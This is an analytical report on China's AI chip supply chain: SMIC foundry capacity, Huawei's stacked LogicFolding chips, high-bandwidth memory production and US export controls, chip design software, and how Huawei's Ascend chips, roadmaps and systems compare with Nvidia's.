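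Huawei's phone chips compete with AI chips for the same production lines. *从回归到持续迭代* (王, 2026) quotes a Huawei manager, Xu Songyu, as saying the company had shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips in the three years since the Kirin 9000S. A 300 mm wafer holds about 450 dies of 140 square millimeters. If every device had a chip of that size and the yield was between 50% and 76%, SMIC would have needed roughly 8,000 to 12,000 wafers a month to supply them. Many of the chips were smaller, so the real number is probably lower, but it is still a substantial share of a scarce supply.

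The shortage is unlikely to end soon. In Ma's report, Zhao described a prevailing industry view that foundry capacity will be very tight in 2027 and stay that way until at least mid-2028. He thought AI processors might remain scarce even after that. SMIC has little reason to lower its prices, because its factories are nearly full and its customers can't go elsewhere.

### Other factories

China's government is trying to spread SMIC's knowledge to other foundries. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, on the government's orders. They suggest that the chip designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head could benefit. Even with a license, Hua Hong would still need enough machines and would have to raise its own yields, which took SMIC years.

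In August 2023, Bloomberg reported a warning from the US Semiconductor Industry Association that Huawei was building a network of chip plants under other companies' names. The association said that Huawei had acquired at least two plants, was building three more, and was receiving about $30 billion from the Chinese government. This could help Huawei get around the Entity List, because suppliers might not know they were serving Huawei.

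BIS has put several companies with suspected links to Huawei on the Entity List. They include Pengxinwei, a Shenzhen foundry run by a former Huawei executive, listed in December 2022, and the memory maker SwaySure, listed in December 2024. In May 2025, the Financial Times used satellite images to identify three new plants in the Guanlan area of Shenzhen. It reported that Huawei ran one, which was meant to make 7 nm phone and AI chips, and that SwaySure and the toolmaker SiCarrier ran the others.

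That August, the newspaper reported that a factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips was due to start production by the end of 2025, with two more to follow in 2026. Together, the three might eventually produce more than SMIC's similar existing lines. Huawei denied that it planned to open its own factories.

If these plants have started up on schedule, China's output could be well above estimates based on SMIC's accounts. But no public teardown appears to have identified an advanced chip from any of them. New factories usually begin with low yields, and these may have fewer experienced engineers than SMIC.

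### Stacking the logic

Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's limits by building chips vertically. In May 2026, He Tingbo, the head of its chip business, presented a technique called LogicFolding and said Huawei would use it to make 1.4 nm-class chips by 2031. TSMC plans to mass-produce chips of that class in 2028. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), SMIC and Huawei are about five years behind TSMC.

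Much of a processor's time and energy goes into sending signals along its wires. LogicFolding divides a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, so a signal can take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one. Chipmakers already stack memory on processors. AMD, for example, sells some with an extra die of fast memory, or cache. Huawei aims to split individual logic circuits between the layers, which is harder.

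Huawei launched the first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) describes photographs of its two dies, which measure about 121 square millimeters each. More than 50 million copper connections join the dies, spaced 1.5 micrometers apart. 王 reports that Huawei plans to reduce the spacing to 1 micrometer in 2027.

Geekerwan, a Chinese hardware review channel, had a laboratory slice the chip open. The upper die does most of the calculations, and the lower one holds cache and input and output circuits, according to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. SMIC apparently makes the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on N+2, though neither SMIC nor Huawei has confirmed this. Each main part of the processor spans both layers, with its cache directly beneath the circuits that use it. This design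 is more closely integrated than AMD's, but it still largely puts memory under logic.

### How well the first stacked chip works

Geekerwan also tested the chip in a folding phone. These are the Geekbench 7 scores, as given in 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026):

| Chip | Year | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1,596 | 6,802 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | 2026 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
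| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3,421 | 10,099 |

The new Kirin was 14% faster than the old one on a single core and 20% faster on all cores. It beat Apple's 2023 chip with all cores running, but was a third slower on a single core. The benchmark wasn't yet adapted to Huawei's operating system, which limited the speed of some cores. 快科技 estimates that the real performance is 10% to 15% higher. Even with that increase, the Kirin's single-core speed would be well below the 2023 Apple chip's.

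The energy savings are more impressive. Geekerwan found that, at the same clock speed, the processor cores used over 30% less power than those of the Kirin 9030 Pro. According to techsoda's summary of Huawei's paper, the new design needs 0.9 volts instead of 1.1 for the same performance. That reduction alone would cut switching power by about a third, so Geekerwan's result is plausible.

Bernstein analysts called LogicFolding an underestimated breakthrough and concluded that it had narrowed Huawei's gap with Apple from about four years to three. But 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026) reports that they also saw yield and heat as unsolved problems for large-scale production.

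### Reasons to doubt the 2031 target

Huawei uses "1.4 nm-class" to compare transistor density, not transistor size. It counts the transistors in all layers of a chip and divides by the area the stack covers. By this measure, the Kirin 9050 Pro has 238 million transistors per square millimeter, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro. The increase comes from using more silicon rather than packing transistors more tightly. The 9050 Pro has two layers, so each square millimeter of silicon holds only about 119 million transistors on average.

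Other companies can stack chips too. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that, counted Huawei's way, an AMD AI chip from 2026 has a theoretical density of 460 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 295 million for Huawei's 2031 target. Huawei would probably need a third layer, some EUV, or much finer DUV patterning to reach even that target. Meanwhile, TSMC's customers will be able to stack dies made on better processes.

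Yield is another problem. B.W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University quoted by techsoda, says that Huawei bonds whole wafers together, partly because export controls are stricter on the machines that place individual dies. The two dies in the Kirin 9050 Pro are the same size, which fits his account. When a factory bonds whole wafers, it can't choose only the good dies, so a working die may end up attached to a broken one. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 79% of the 121-square-millimeter dies would work, but only 62% of the pairs would, even if the bonding never failed. At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, only 30% of the pairs would work.

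The problem would be much worse for AI chips. If Huawei bonded two 665-square-millimeter dies in this way, only 7% of the pairs would be flawless at 0.2 defects per square centimeter. Spare circuits would make some of the flawed pairs usable, and Huawei could use smaller dies to reduce the losses. An AI chip also produces far more heat than a phone chip, and stacking makes that heat harder to remove.

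Huawei does not expect to use LogicFolding in AI chips soon. *绝境突围的麒麟芯片* (吕, 2026) reports that the first AI chip to use it will be the Ascend 990. The Ascend 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, so at one new chip a year, the 990 would arrive in about 2030. Until then, Huawei will have to make its AI chips from ordinary, single-layer dies.

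## High-bandwidth memory and chip packaging

China also has trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its AI chips. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip. Huawei mostly used Samsung's HBM until a US rule stopped direct sales at the end of 2024. Chinese memory makers are only now starting to produce comparable HBM, in small quantities.

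### Why memory speed limits an AI chip

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, because the processor die is far too small to hold them. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and the chip reads just these "active" weights. For a single user, this sets a limit:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

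Suppose a model has 70 billion active weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 can read 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second, according to AnandTech's *Micron Unveils HBM3 Gen2 Memory*, so it needs about 21 milliseconds to read the weights for each token and can generate at most 48 tokens per second. The newer GB200 reads 8 TB per second, which raises the limit to 114.

The arithmetic takes much less time than reading the weights from memory. Each weight requires about two operations per token, and the H100 could finish all 140 billion operations in 0.07 milliseconds. With one user, its calculating circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. Nvidia's H20 has only 15% of the H100's calculating speed, but it reads 4 TB per second from memory, so its limit in this example is 57 tokens per second.

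Companies use a chip more fully by serving many users together, since one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. But the chip also has to store and read a record of each user's conversation, called the KV cache, which grows with every token. The model in this example would leave only 10 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory for everyone's conversations. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that when models produce long chains of reasoning, some operators serve fewer users at once, which makes each answer more expensive.

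Training usually depends less on memory bandwidth than inference does, because the chip processes many tokens at once. Reinforcement learning is an exception because much of the work is inference, with the model generating huge numbers of answers for software to score.

### How a memory maker builds a stack

HBM uses dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the same basic technology as a computer's main memory. An HBM3E stack, the type in most current AI chips, has 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of a base die that communicates with the processor. The stack has 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 on an ordinary memory module. Each connection carries 9.2 billion bits per second, for a total of about 1.2 TB per second.

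Production goes roughly like this:

1. The factory makes DRAM wafers, etches deep holes in them and fills the holes with metal. These "through-silicon vias" will carry power and data between the layers.
2. It adds tiny metal bumps, attaches each wafer to a temporary carrier for support, and grinds down the back until the metal shows. A 12-layer HBM3E stack has to fit into 0.72 mm, so the dies are very thin and can easily warp or break.
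3. It tests the dies and cuts them apart.
4. A bonding machine places the dies on top of each other, aligned to within a few micrometers. Heat joins the bumps, and a filler between the layers holds the stack together and helps to carry heat away.
5. The factory tests whether the finished stack reaches its promised speed without overheating.

A fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has the same chance p of bonding successfully, the yield of a stack with n layers is pⁿ:

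| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

Real stacks are less predictable. A slight tilt that is harmless in a few layers can become serious in a taller stack. Patel and colleagues think that manufacturers lose more in making the DRAM dies than in stacking them, partly because it is hard to deliver enough power to the upper layers. Some faults appear only later, and HBM is the most common cause of GPU failures in large data centers.

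### Joining the memory to the processor

The memory stacks connect to the processor through a shared base called an interposer, which has much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board. The stacks have to sit right next to the processor to save time and energy. They usually sit along only two of its edges because the other two are used for connections to the rest of the system. This limits how many stacks fit, so designers add memory by making the stacks taller.

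A packaging mistake is expensive. Huawei's Ascend 910C has eight HBM stacks, and a bad connection to one of them can ruin the processor dies and the other seven stacks.

China has a large packaging industry. JCET is one of the world's biggest packaging contractors, and Tongfu packages processors for AMD. Most of the industry's work is simpler than joining HBM to a processor, but Chinese companies can do that as well. The wires in the interposer that connects the two are more than ten times as wide as the finest ones on a processor, so a factory can print them with old lithography machines. China's capacity and yield for this work are harder to judge. Grunewald and Akula assume that 70% of its packaged AI chips work.

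SJSemi, which packages Huawei's own HBM, has been on the Entity List since 2020, but enforcement has not been severe. The American foundry GlobalFoundries sent SJSemi more than $17 million of chip wafers without a license and paid a $500,000 penalty in 2024.

### The three leading producers

SK Hynix developed the first HBM with AMD in 2013, became Nvidia's main supplier, and had about half of the HBM market in mid-2026. Samsung has had more trouble with yields, but in July 2026 it said it had expanded HBM4 sales and sent customers samples of the following generation. Micron skipped standard HBM3 and started with HBM3E. It says its HBM4 stacks hold 36 GB and have a bandwidth of more than 2.8 TB per second.

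### The December 2024 control

BIS restricted HBM sales to China in a rule that took effect on December 2, 2024. The rule covers any stack with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB per second per square millimeter (Alston & Bird, 2024). An early Samsung HBM2 stack delivered 256 GB per second from 92 square millimeters, a density of 2.8, so the rule covers even technology from 2016.

Most HBM comes from South Korea, so controlling only American exports would have achieved little. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that BIS added HBM to the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Because Samsung and SK Hynix use American technology, the rule requires them to get a US license to sell HBM to China.

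Some less advanced stacks qualify for an exception under strict conditions. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), a US government notice, the supplier must come from the United States or a partner country and ship the memory directly to the packaging company. If that company is Chinese-owned, it must return the finished product to the supplier, who can then deliver it to the buyer.

The export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) applies to loose stacks. Once HBM is packaged with a processor, the legal test depends on the processor's performance. Dealers have exploited this by importing packages with very weak processors and removing the memory. Grunewald and Akula cited a judgment in February 2026 that the trade had been contained, but *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), summarizing a report by The Information, describes it as active in November. Nobody has published reliable figures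 on the trade's volume.

### How much China stockpiled

Companies had until December 31 to comply with the HBM restrictions. Chinese buyers reportedly bought 7 million HBM chips from Samsung in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Huawei and Baidu had already bought 6 million stacks during the nine months when the US government was signaling that controls were coming.

Grunewald and Akula call the first figure "chips" and the second "stacks", but they must mean stacks in both cases. They calculate that the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, which is 13 million divided by the eight stacks in each. They also value the 7 million at over $1 billion, or more than $140 each, which is far too much for a single DRAM die.

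Another published figure, more than 11 million stacks, is probably also an estimate of the total, since it is much closer to 13 million than to 7 million. That would be enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs. Both results assume that Huawei got all the memory and that no packages failed. With a packaging yield of 70%, 13 million stacks would produce about 1.1 million working chips.

The stockpile also becomes less useful as chips improve. The 910C needs eight stacks to reach about the same memory bandwidth as the H100, so each stack provides only about 0.4 TB per second. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will have 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 TB per second. Reaching that bandwidth would take 24 of the older stacks, while eight 12-layer HBM3E stacks would provide exactly that capacity and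 bandwidth.

### CXMT's progress

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker and the fourth-largest in the world, with 10% of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It is already competitive in some ordinary memory. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) reports that its latest smartphone memory matches the speed of mainstream high-end products from the three leaders. It is further behind in HBM:

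| Generation | Approximate bandwidth per stack | Leaders' first volume production | CXMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 0.26 TB per second | 2016 | By 2025 |
| HBM3 | 0.8 TB per second | 2022 | Reportedly delayed to the second half of 2026 |
| HBM3E | 1.2 TB per second | 2024 | Small quantities in late 2026 |
| HBM4 | 2 to 2.8 TB per second | 2026 | None reported |

Mujtaba reported the HBM3 delay in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. CXMT has gone ahead with HBM3E anyway. In October 2026, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cited two unnamed people as saying the company had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. One of the two people expected limited production to begin within two months. T-Head and Cambricon are testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough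 in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*.

About 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E meets its specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. If all the losses came from bonding 12-layer stacks, CXMT would be bonding 87% to 90% of layers successfully and SK Hynix 97%. A fairly small improvement at each layer could therefore raise CXMT's output a lot. But one of the sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests, so higher yields alone wouldn't allow CXMT to match SK Hynix.

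In February, Grunewald and Akula guessed that Chinese companies could make about 7 million HBM stacks in 2026, mostly HBM3, enough for 600,000 AI chips. (They wrote "dies", but their calculation works only for stacks.) They stressed that the estimate was highly uncertain. Given CXMT's delay and low yields, it now looks too high.

### Huawei's own memory

Huawei announced in September 2025 that it had designed two types of HBM for its Ascend 950 series. The cheaper one, HiBL 1.0, is for processing users' requests before the model starts to answer. HiZQ 2.0 is for training and generating answers. It holds 144 GB and transfers 4 TB per second. Huawei hasn't said who manufactures either one. In 2025, Patel and colleagues identified XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, as the producer of Huawei's HBM wafers, and described its capacity as suitable for research rather than high-volume production.

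Huawei plans to present a more ambitious design at an engineering conference in February 2027. According to 王 (2026), *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, the paper's title describes five bonded layers with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as standard HBM4. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) says the connections are also twice as dense as those in the chips Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce.

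More connections let Huawei reach a given bandwidth with slower signals. 4,096 connections running at 4 billion bits per second each, less than half the speed of the fastest HBM3E, would carry about 2 TB per second. But Huawei plans to bond whole wafers, as it apparently does for its stacked phone chip, so it can't discard bad dies first. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of five-layer stacks would have no bad dies. It is also unclear whether the design is related to the memory planned for Ascend chips.

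Huawei still seems to need foreign memory. Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020, and both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules.

### The machines behind the memory

CXMT makes its DRAM with imported machines, including immersion lithography tools from ASML. It doesn't strictly need EUV machines to make HBM3E. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* found that Micron makes its HBM3E with a DRAM process called 1β, and Micron developed that process without EUV.

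HBM requires extra machines to etch and fill the vias, grind the wafers, bond the dies and inspect the bumps. CXMT stockpiled many of these, and its equipment should last through 2026 or 2027, according to one analysis cited by Grunewald and Akula. After that, it would struggle to expand and to develop newer generations. BIS left CXMT off the Entity List in December 2024, which Grunewald and Akula attribute to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron. XMC is on the list, so Huawei's own supply chain may have more trouble getting machines than CXMT.

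Even SK Hynix, the market leader, can be vulnerable to a supplier. In April 2025 the South Korean company Hanmi, which made nearly all of SK Hynix's bonding machines, withdrew its service engineers in a dispute over orders placed with a competitor. Patel and colleagues thought that without the engineers, SK Hynix would within months, or even weeks, have become unable to ship its most important products. The engineers returned after SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi.

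Grunewald and Akula wrote that the US rules didn't cover equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without bumps. Hybrid bonding saves height, and future stacks with more layers will probably need it. The design Huawei presented at a conference uses it.

### How the world shortage affects China

AI companies everywhere want more HBM than the three leading manufacturers can make, and Chinese buyers also have to pay the dealers who get it past the controls. A Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan said that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, eight stacks for an Ascend 960DT would cost about $32,000.

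These costs have raised the prices of Chinese AI chips. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), based on unnamed sources, gives these figures for Huawei's cards:

| Card | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 yuan in January | Over 110,000 yuan |
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 yuan in January | Over 80,000 yuan |
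| Ascend 950DT | 20% to 50% more in September than in July | Over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) |

Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX made similar increases. Iluvatar also diverted chips intended for its own use to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The shortage makes customers willing to accept HBM from CXMT that is slower and more expensive than the foreign product. But ordinary DRAM is also scarce and expensive, and HBM uses far more silicon per gigabyte. SK Hynix's HBM3 takes nearly twice the area of its DDR4 to store the same amount of data. If only a quarter of CXMT's HBM is usable, each working gigabyte could take about seven times as much silicon as ordinary memory. CXMT could instead use those wafers to make ordinary memory and sell it at high prices, so until yields improve, it may need government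 pressure or support to make much more HBM.

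## Chip design, design software and the programs that run on the chips

Chinese companies can design advanced chips. Huawei's phone processors reached 7 nm in the same year as Apple's, and TSMC made both. But American companies lead in the software that designers need to turn their ideas into a layout, and in the software that customers need to run AI models on the finished chip.

### What design software does

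The code for a chip might specify, for example, that a circuit should multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Electronic design automation (EDA) tools turn that code into a finished layout in these steps:

1. A synthesis tool turns the code into a list of logic gates, chosen from a library of small circuits that the foundry can make.
2. A placement tool gives each gate a position, and a routing tool draws the wires between them on a dozen or more layers.
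3. A timing tool calculates whether every signal will arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock. At 2 billion ticks per second, a signal has half a nanosecond.
4. A verification tool compares the layout with the original design and with the foundry's manufacturing rules.

Moving a gate to speed up one signal can break a manufacturing rule somewhere else, so engineers repeat these steps many times.

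The tools rely on files from the foundry that describe how its transistors and wires behave. The foundry makes test chips and measures them, and the EDA companies adjust their tools until the tools' predictions match the measurements. If a tool underestimates delays by a few percent, the chip may not run at its intended speed, which is expensive to correct after manufacture. Designers therefore want tools that the foundry has tested on the same process. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens have done this work with TSMC for many generations. Even with excellent software, a new supplier could lack those years of measurements.

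### The 2025 restriction and China's own suppliers

Huawei lost normal access to American chip design software after the US put it on the Entity List in 2019. In August 2022, the US also restricted software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the newest type. Other Chinese designers could still buy most design tools.

In late May 2025, BIS sent letters telling the three leading suppliers of EDA software that they needed a license to sell it to China. Synopsys ordered its staff there to stop sales and support. The US government withdrew the requirement on July 2, as part of the deal over Chinese magnets.

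Five weeks was too short to stop most projects, because software that customers had already installed generally kept working. But the three companies had over 70% of China's EDA market, and some customers put off new work. In September, Synopsys told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China. Its shares fell by about a third in a day, though problems at a large foundry customer also contributed.

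A permanent cutoff from design software would probably do its damage gradually. A chip designer could keep using an old copy, licensed or not, for a manufacturing process that changes little. Moving to a new process would be harder, because the tools need new files and tests for it.

Empyrean, China's largest EDA company, offers complete sets of tools for designing display panels and analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and radio waves. Its tools for large digital chips, including AI processors, are weaker. BIS put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024. Another Chinese supplier, Primarius, specializes in modeling transistors and simulating circuits. Huawei said in 2023 that it had developed tools with Chinese partners for designing chips at 14 nm and above. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party still describes Chinese designers as dependent on the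 three Western suppliers.

Export controls may help Chinese suppliers of design software, because American companies need a license to help SMIC with its advanced processes. That gives SMIC a good reason to share its measurements with Empyrean and other Chinese suppliers. Huawei's recent chips show that it has design tools good enough for SMIC's 7 nm-class processes, though it hasn't disclosed how many of those tools are Chinese.

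### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

The table compares Huawei's main AI chips with three of Nvidia's. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US legal measure of speed. The power figures include each chip's share of the power used by the processors, networking and cooling in its system.

| Chip | Manufacturing | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 7 nm-class, SMIC or TSMC | About 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | About 1,460 W |
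| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Presumably SMIC | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | No public figure |
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | TSMC 4 nm | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | About 1,275 W |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | TSMC 4 nm | 60,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | About 2,000 W |
| Nvidia Rubin (due in late 2026) | TSMC 3 nm | 200,000 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | Roughly 3,000 W |

The B300 has 7.5 times the TPP of the 950DT but only twice the memory and bandwidth. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text, so Huawei is closer to Nvidia in inference than in training.

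By TPP, the 950DT is a third slower than the older 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make good chips in China, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier ones. That is possible, but TPP leaves out an improvement. The 950DT can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format that developers increasingly use. The 910C doesn't support that format and performs about 750 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Users can convert a model to 8-bit integers, which the 910C processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but this takes extra work and can make the model less accurate.

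A chip's rated speed can also overstate how well it performs in use. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs only 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, although its rated speed (TPP) is about 80% as high.

### The roadmap and the seventeenfold gap

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced a three-year plan for the company's AI chips in a September 2025 speech (Xu (2025), *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). The 950PR chip, for processing prompts and making recommendations, would come out in early 2026, and the 950DT, for training and generating answers, would follow late that year. The two chips use the same processor die but different memory. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the 950PR with 128 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second, less than half the 950DT's bandwidth.

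A year later, Huawei moved up the release of its next generation of chips. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reports that the 960DT will arrive three quarters earlier than planned and the 960PR one quarter earlier. The speeds below are in quadrillions of operations per second, on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and those in the new plan come from ServerNews.

| Chip | Date in 2025 plan | Speed in 2025 plan (8-bit / 4-bit) | Date in 2026 plan | Speed in 2026 plan (8-bit / 4-bit) |
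|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Late 2027 | 2 / 4 | Early 2027 | 2 / 4 |
| Ascend 960PR | Late 2027 | 2 / 4 | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 / 8 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 4 / 8 | 2028 | 3.6 / 14 |
| Ascend 980 | Not announced | Not announced | 2029 | 7.2 / 28 |

The 2025 plan listed the 960 as a single chip. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, writes that the 960PR's 4-bit speed is twice what Huawei had led people to expect. The 970's 4-bit speed also rose, while its 8-bit speed fell slightly. Much of the improvement therefore comes from processing less precise numbers faster, which helps with inference, but training usually needs more precision.

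McGuire calculated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and predicted they would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Dividing the TPP of the B300 (60,000) and Rubin (200,000) by that of the 910C (12,000) gives about the same ratios. Under Huawei's first plan, nothing faster than the 910C would have arrived until the end of 2027.

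Under the new plan, the 960DT has a TPP of 16,000, so Rubin would be 12.5 times as powerful. The 960PR's 4-bit speed gives it a TPP of 32,000, so Rubin would be about 6 times as powerful as that chip. But the 960PR has a memory bandwidth of only 2.4 TB per second and isn't meant for training, so 12.5 is the better estimate for companies that want to train models.

In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra, a chip about twice as fast as Rubin, for the second half of 2027. If it arrives on time, it will be 12.5 times as powerful as the 960PR and 25 times as powerful as the 960DT. A seventeenfold gap is therefore still plausible, but it is no longer the obvious forecast. The gap grows from its 2025 level in all of these comparisons. The gap in memory bandwidth grows much less. Rubin has 2.3 times the bandwidth of the 960DT, while the B300 has twice the bandwidth of the 950DT.

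Huawei's own marketing implies a similar gap. Xu said that a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, which contains 72 Rubin chips (the name counts the two dies in each). By that comparison, one Rubin has as much computing power as 17 Ascend 950DTs.

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei doesn't dispute that its chips are slower. Xu, quoted in China Daily, blames US sanctions, which prevent Huawei from using TSMC, and presents the company's networking experience as the answer. Huawei plans to connect enough chips that the whole system can compete with Nvidia's.

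Large models don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of the model and the chips exchange results, often after every layer of calculations. Nvidia connects 72 GPUs in a single rack with copper cables, which are cheap and reliable but work only over short distances. Huawei needs more chips and therefore more racks. Xu said copper could connect at most two racks, so Huawei uses optical cables, with modules at each end that convert electrical signals into light and back.

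Huawei launched its first large system of this type in March 2025. The CloudMatrix 384 is a cloud service based on it, with 384 Ascend 910Cs. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the leading system at the time:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| Memory | 49 TB | 14 TB |
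| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |

The Huawei system is faster overall, but it needs more than five times as many chips and 2.3 times as much energy per operation. It also has 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip, and each one uses power and can fail.

The extra electricity is affordable. Nvidia systems with the same total speed would use about 242 kW, which is 317 kW less than the CloudMatrix. Over a year the difference is 2.8 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $220,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The CloudMatrix itself reportedly costs around $8 million. The number of chips it needs is a bigger problem, because SMIC's capacity and the supply of memory limit how many Huawei can make.

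In June 2025, engineers from Huawei and the Chinese startup SiliconFlow published *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, which measured how fast Huawei's 910C chips ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second across all its users, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek had reported about 1,850 for its own Nvidia H800s. When the engineers reduced the wait to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second because each chip could serve fewer users at once. The engineers had written much of the software specifically for this system and model, so other users might get less output from the chips. Still, the results show that 910Cs can run a large model about as well as the H800, a restricted chip from 2023.

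Huawei's newer systems are much larger. The Atlas 950, announced in 2025, links up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets and takes up 1,000 square meters. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 systems are in commercial use, and that the next version will link 4,096 Ascend 960s. That system uses near-packaged optics, which put the parts that convert signals into light next to the processor. Huawei says 5,500 of its optical units replace 40,000 plug-in modules and save more than 550 kW, or about 134 watts per chip.

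According to Li (2026), in *Huawei Connect 2026*, the new system is designed for models with up to 10 trillion parameters (weights). Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, describes clusters of 15,488 chips rated at 120 quintillion operations per second. That is about 7.7 quadrillion per chip, which fits the 960PR's 4-bit speed. These figures are specifications, not measurements of real workloads.

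Huawei also plans to combine its systems into clusters of up to 512,000 chips. Failures become a serious problem at that size. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. With five times as many equally reliable chips, there would be one about every 37 minutes. Many of these failures force the developer to restart training from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the lost work.

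### Why developers stay with Nvidia's software

Nvidia has offered CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs, since 2007. CUDA programmers write "kernels", small programs that run on thousands of parts of the chip at once. To run fast, a kernel has to divide the data well and fetch it from memory before the calculating circuits need it. Nvidia supplies libraries of kernels for common operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers or passing results between GPUs.

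Most AI researchers never write kernels. They use PyTorch, a free programming framework that calls Nvidia's libraries in the background. Huawei has an equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, and an adapter that lets PyTorch use it. In principle, a developer can switch to an Ascend chip by changing a few lines of code.

In practice, the move often takes much longer. A new model may use an operation for which CANN has no fast kernel, so someone has to write one. The operation's output may also differ slightly from what it would be on Nvidia's chips, and small errors can build up during training. If a training run goes wrong after two weeks, the cause could be the data, the model, a faulty chip or a bug in a library. Nvidia's users have been finding and fixing such bugs for almost two decades, while far fewer people have tested CANN.

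Huawei has tried to make its chips easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips worked best when applying the same operation to long rows of data. The 950 series also supports a programming style similar to Nvidia's, in which many small threads each handle their own piece of data. The new chips can read memory in blocks of 128 bytes rather than 512, so a program that needs 64 bytes from a random location wastes half of what it reads instead of seven-eighths.

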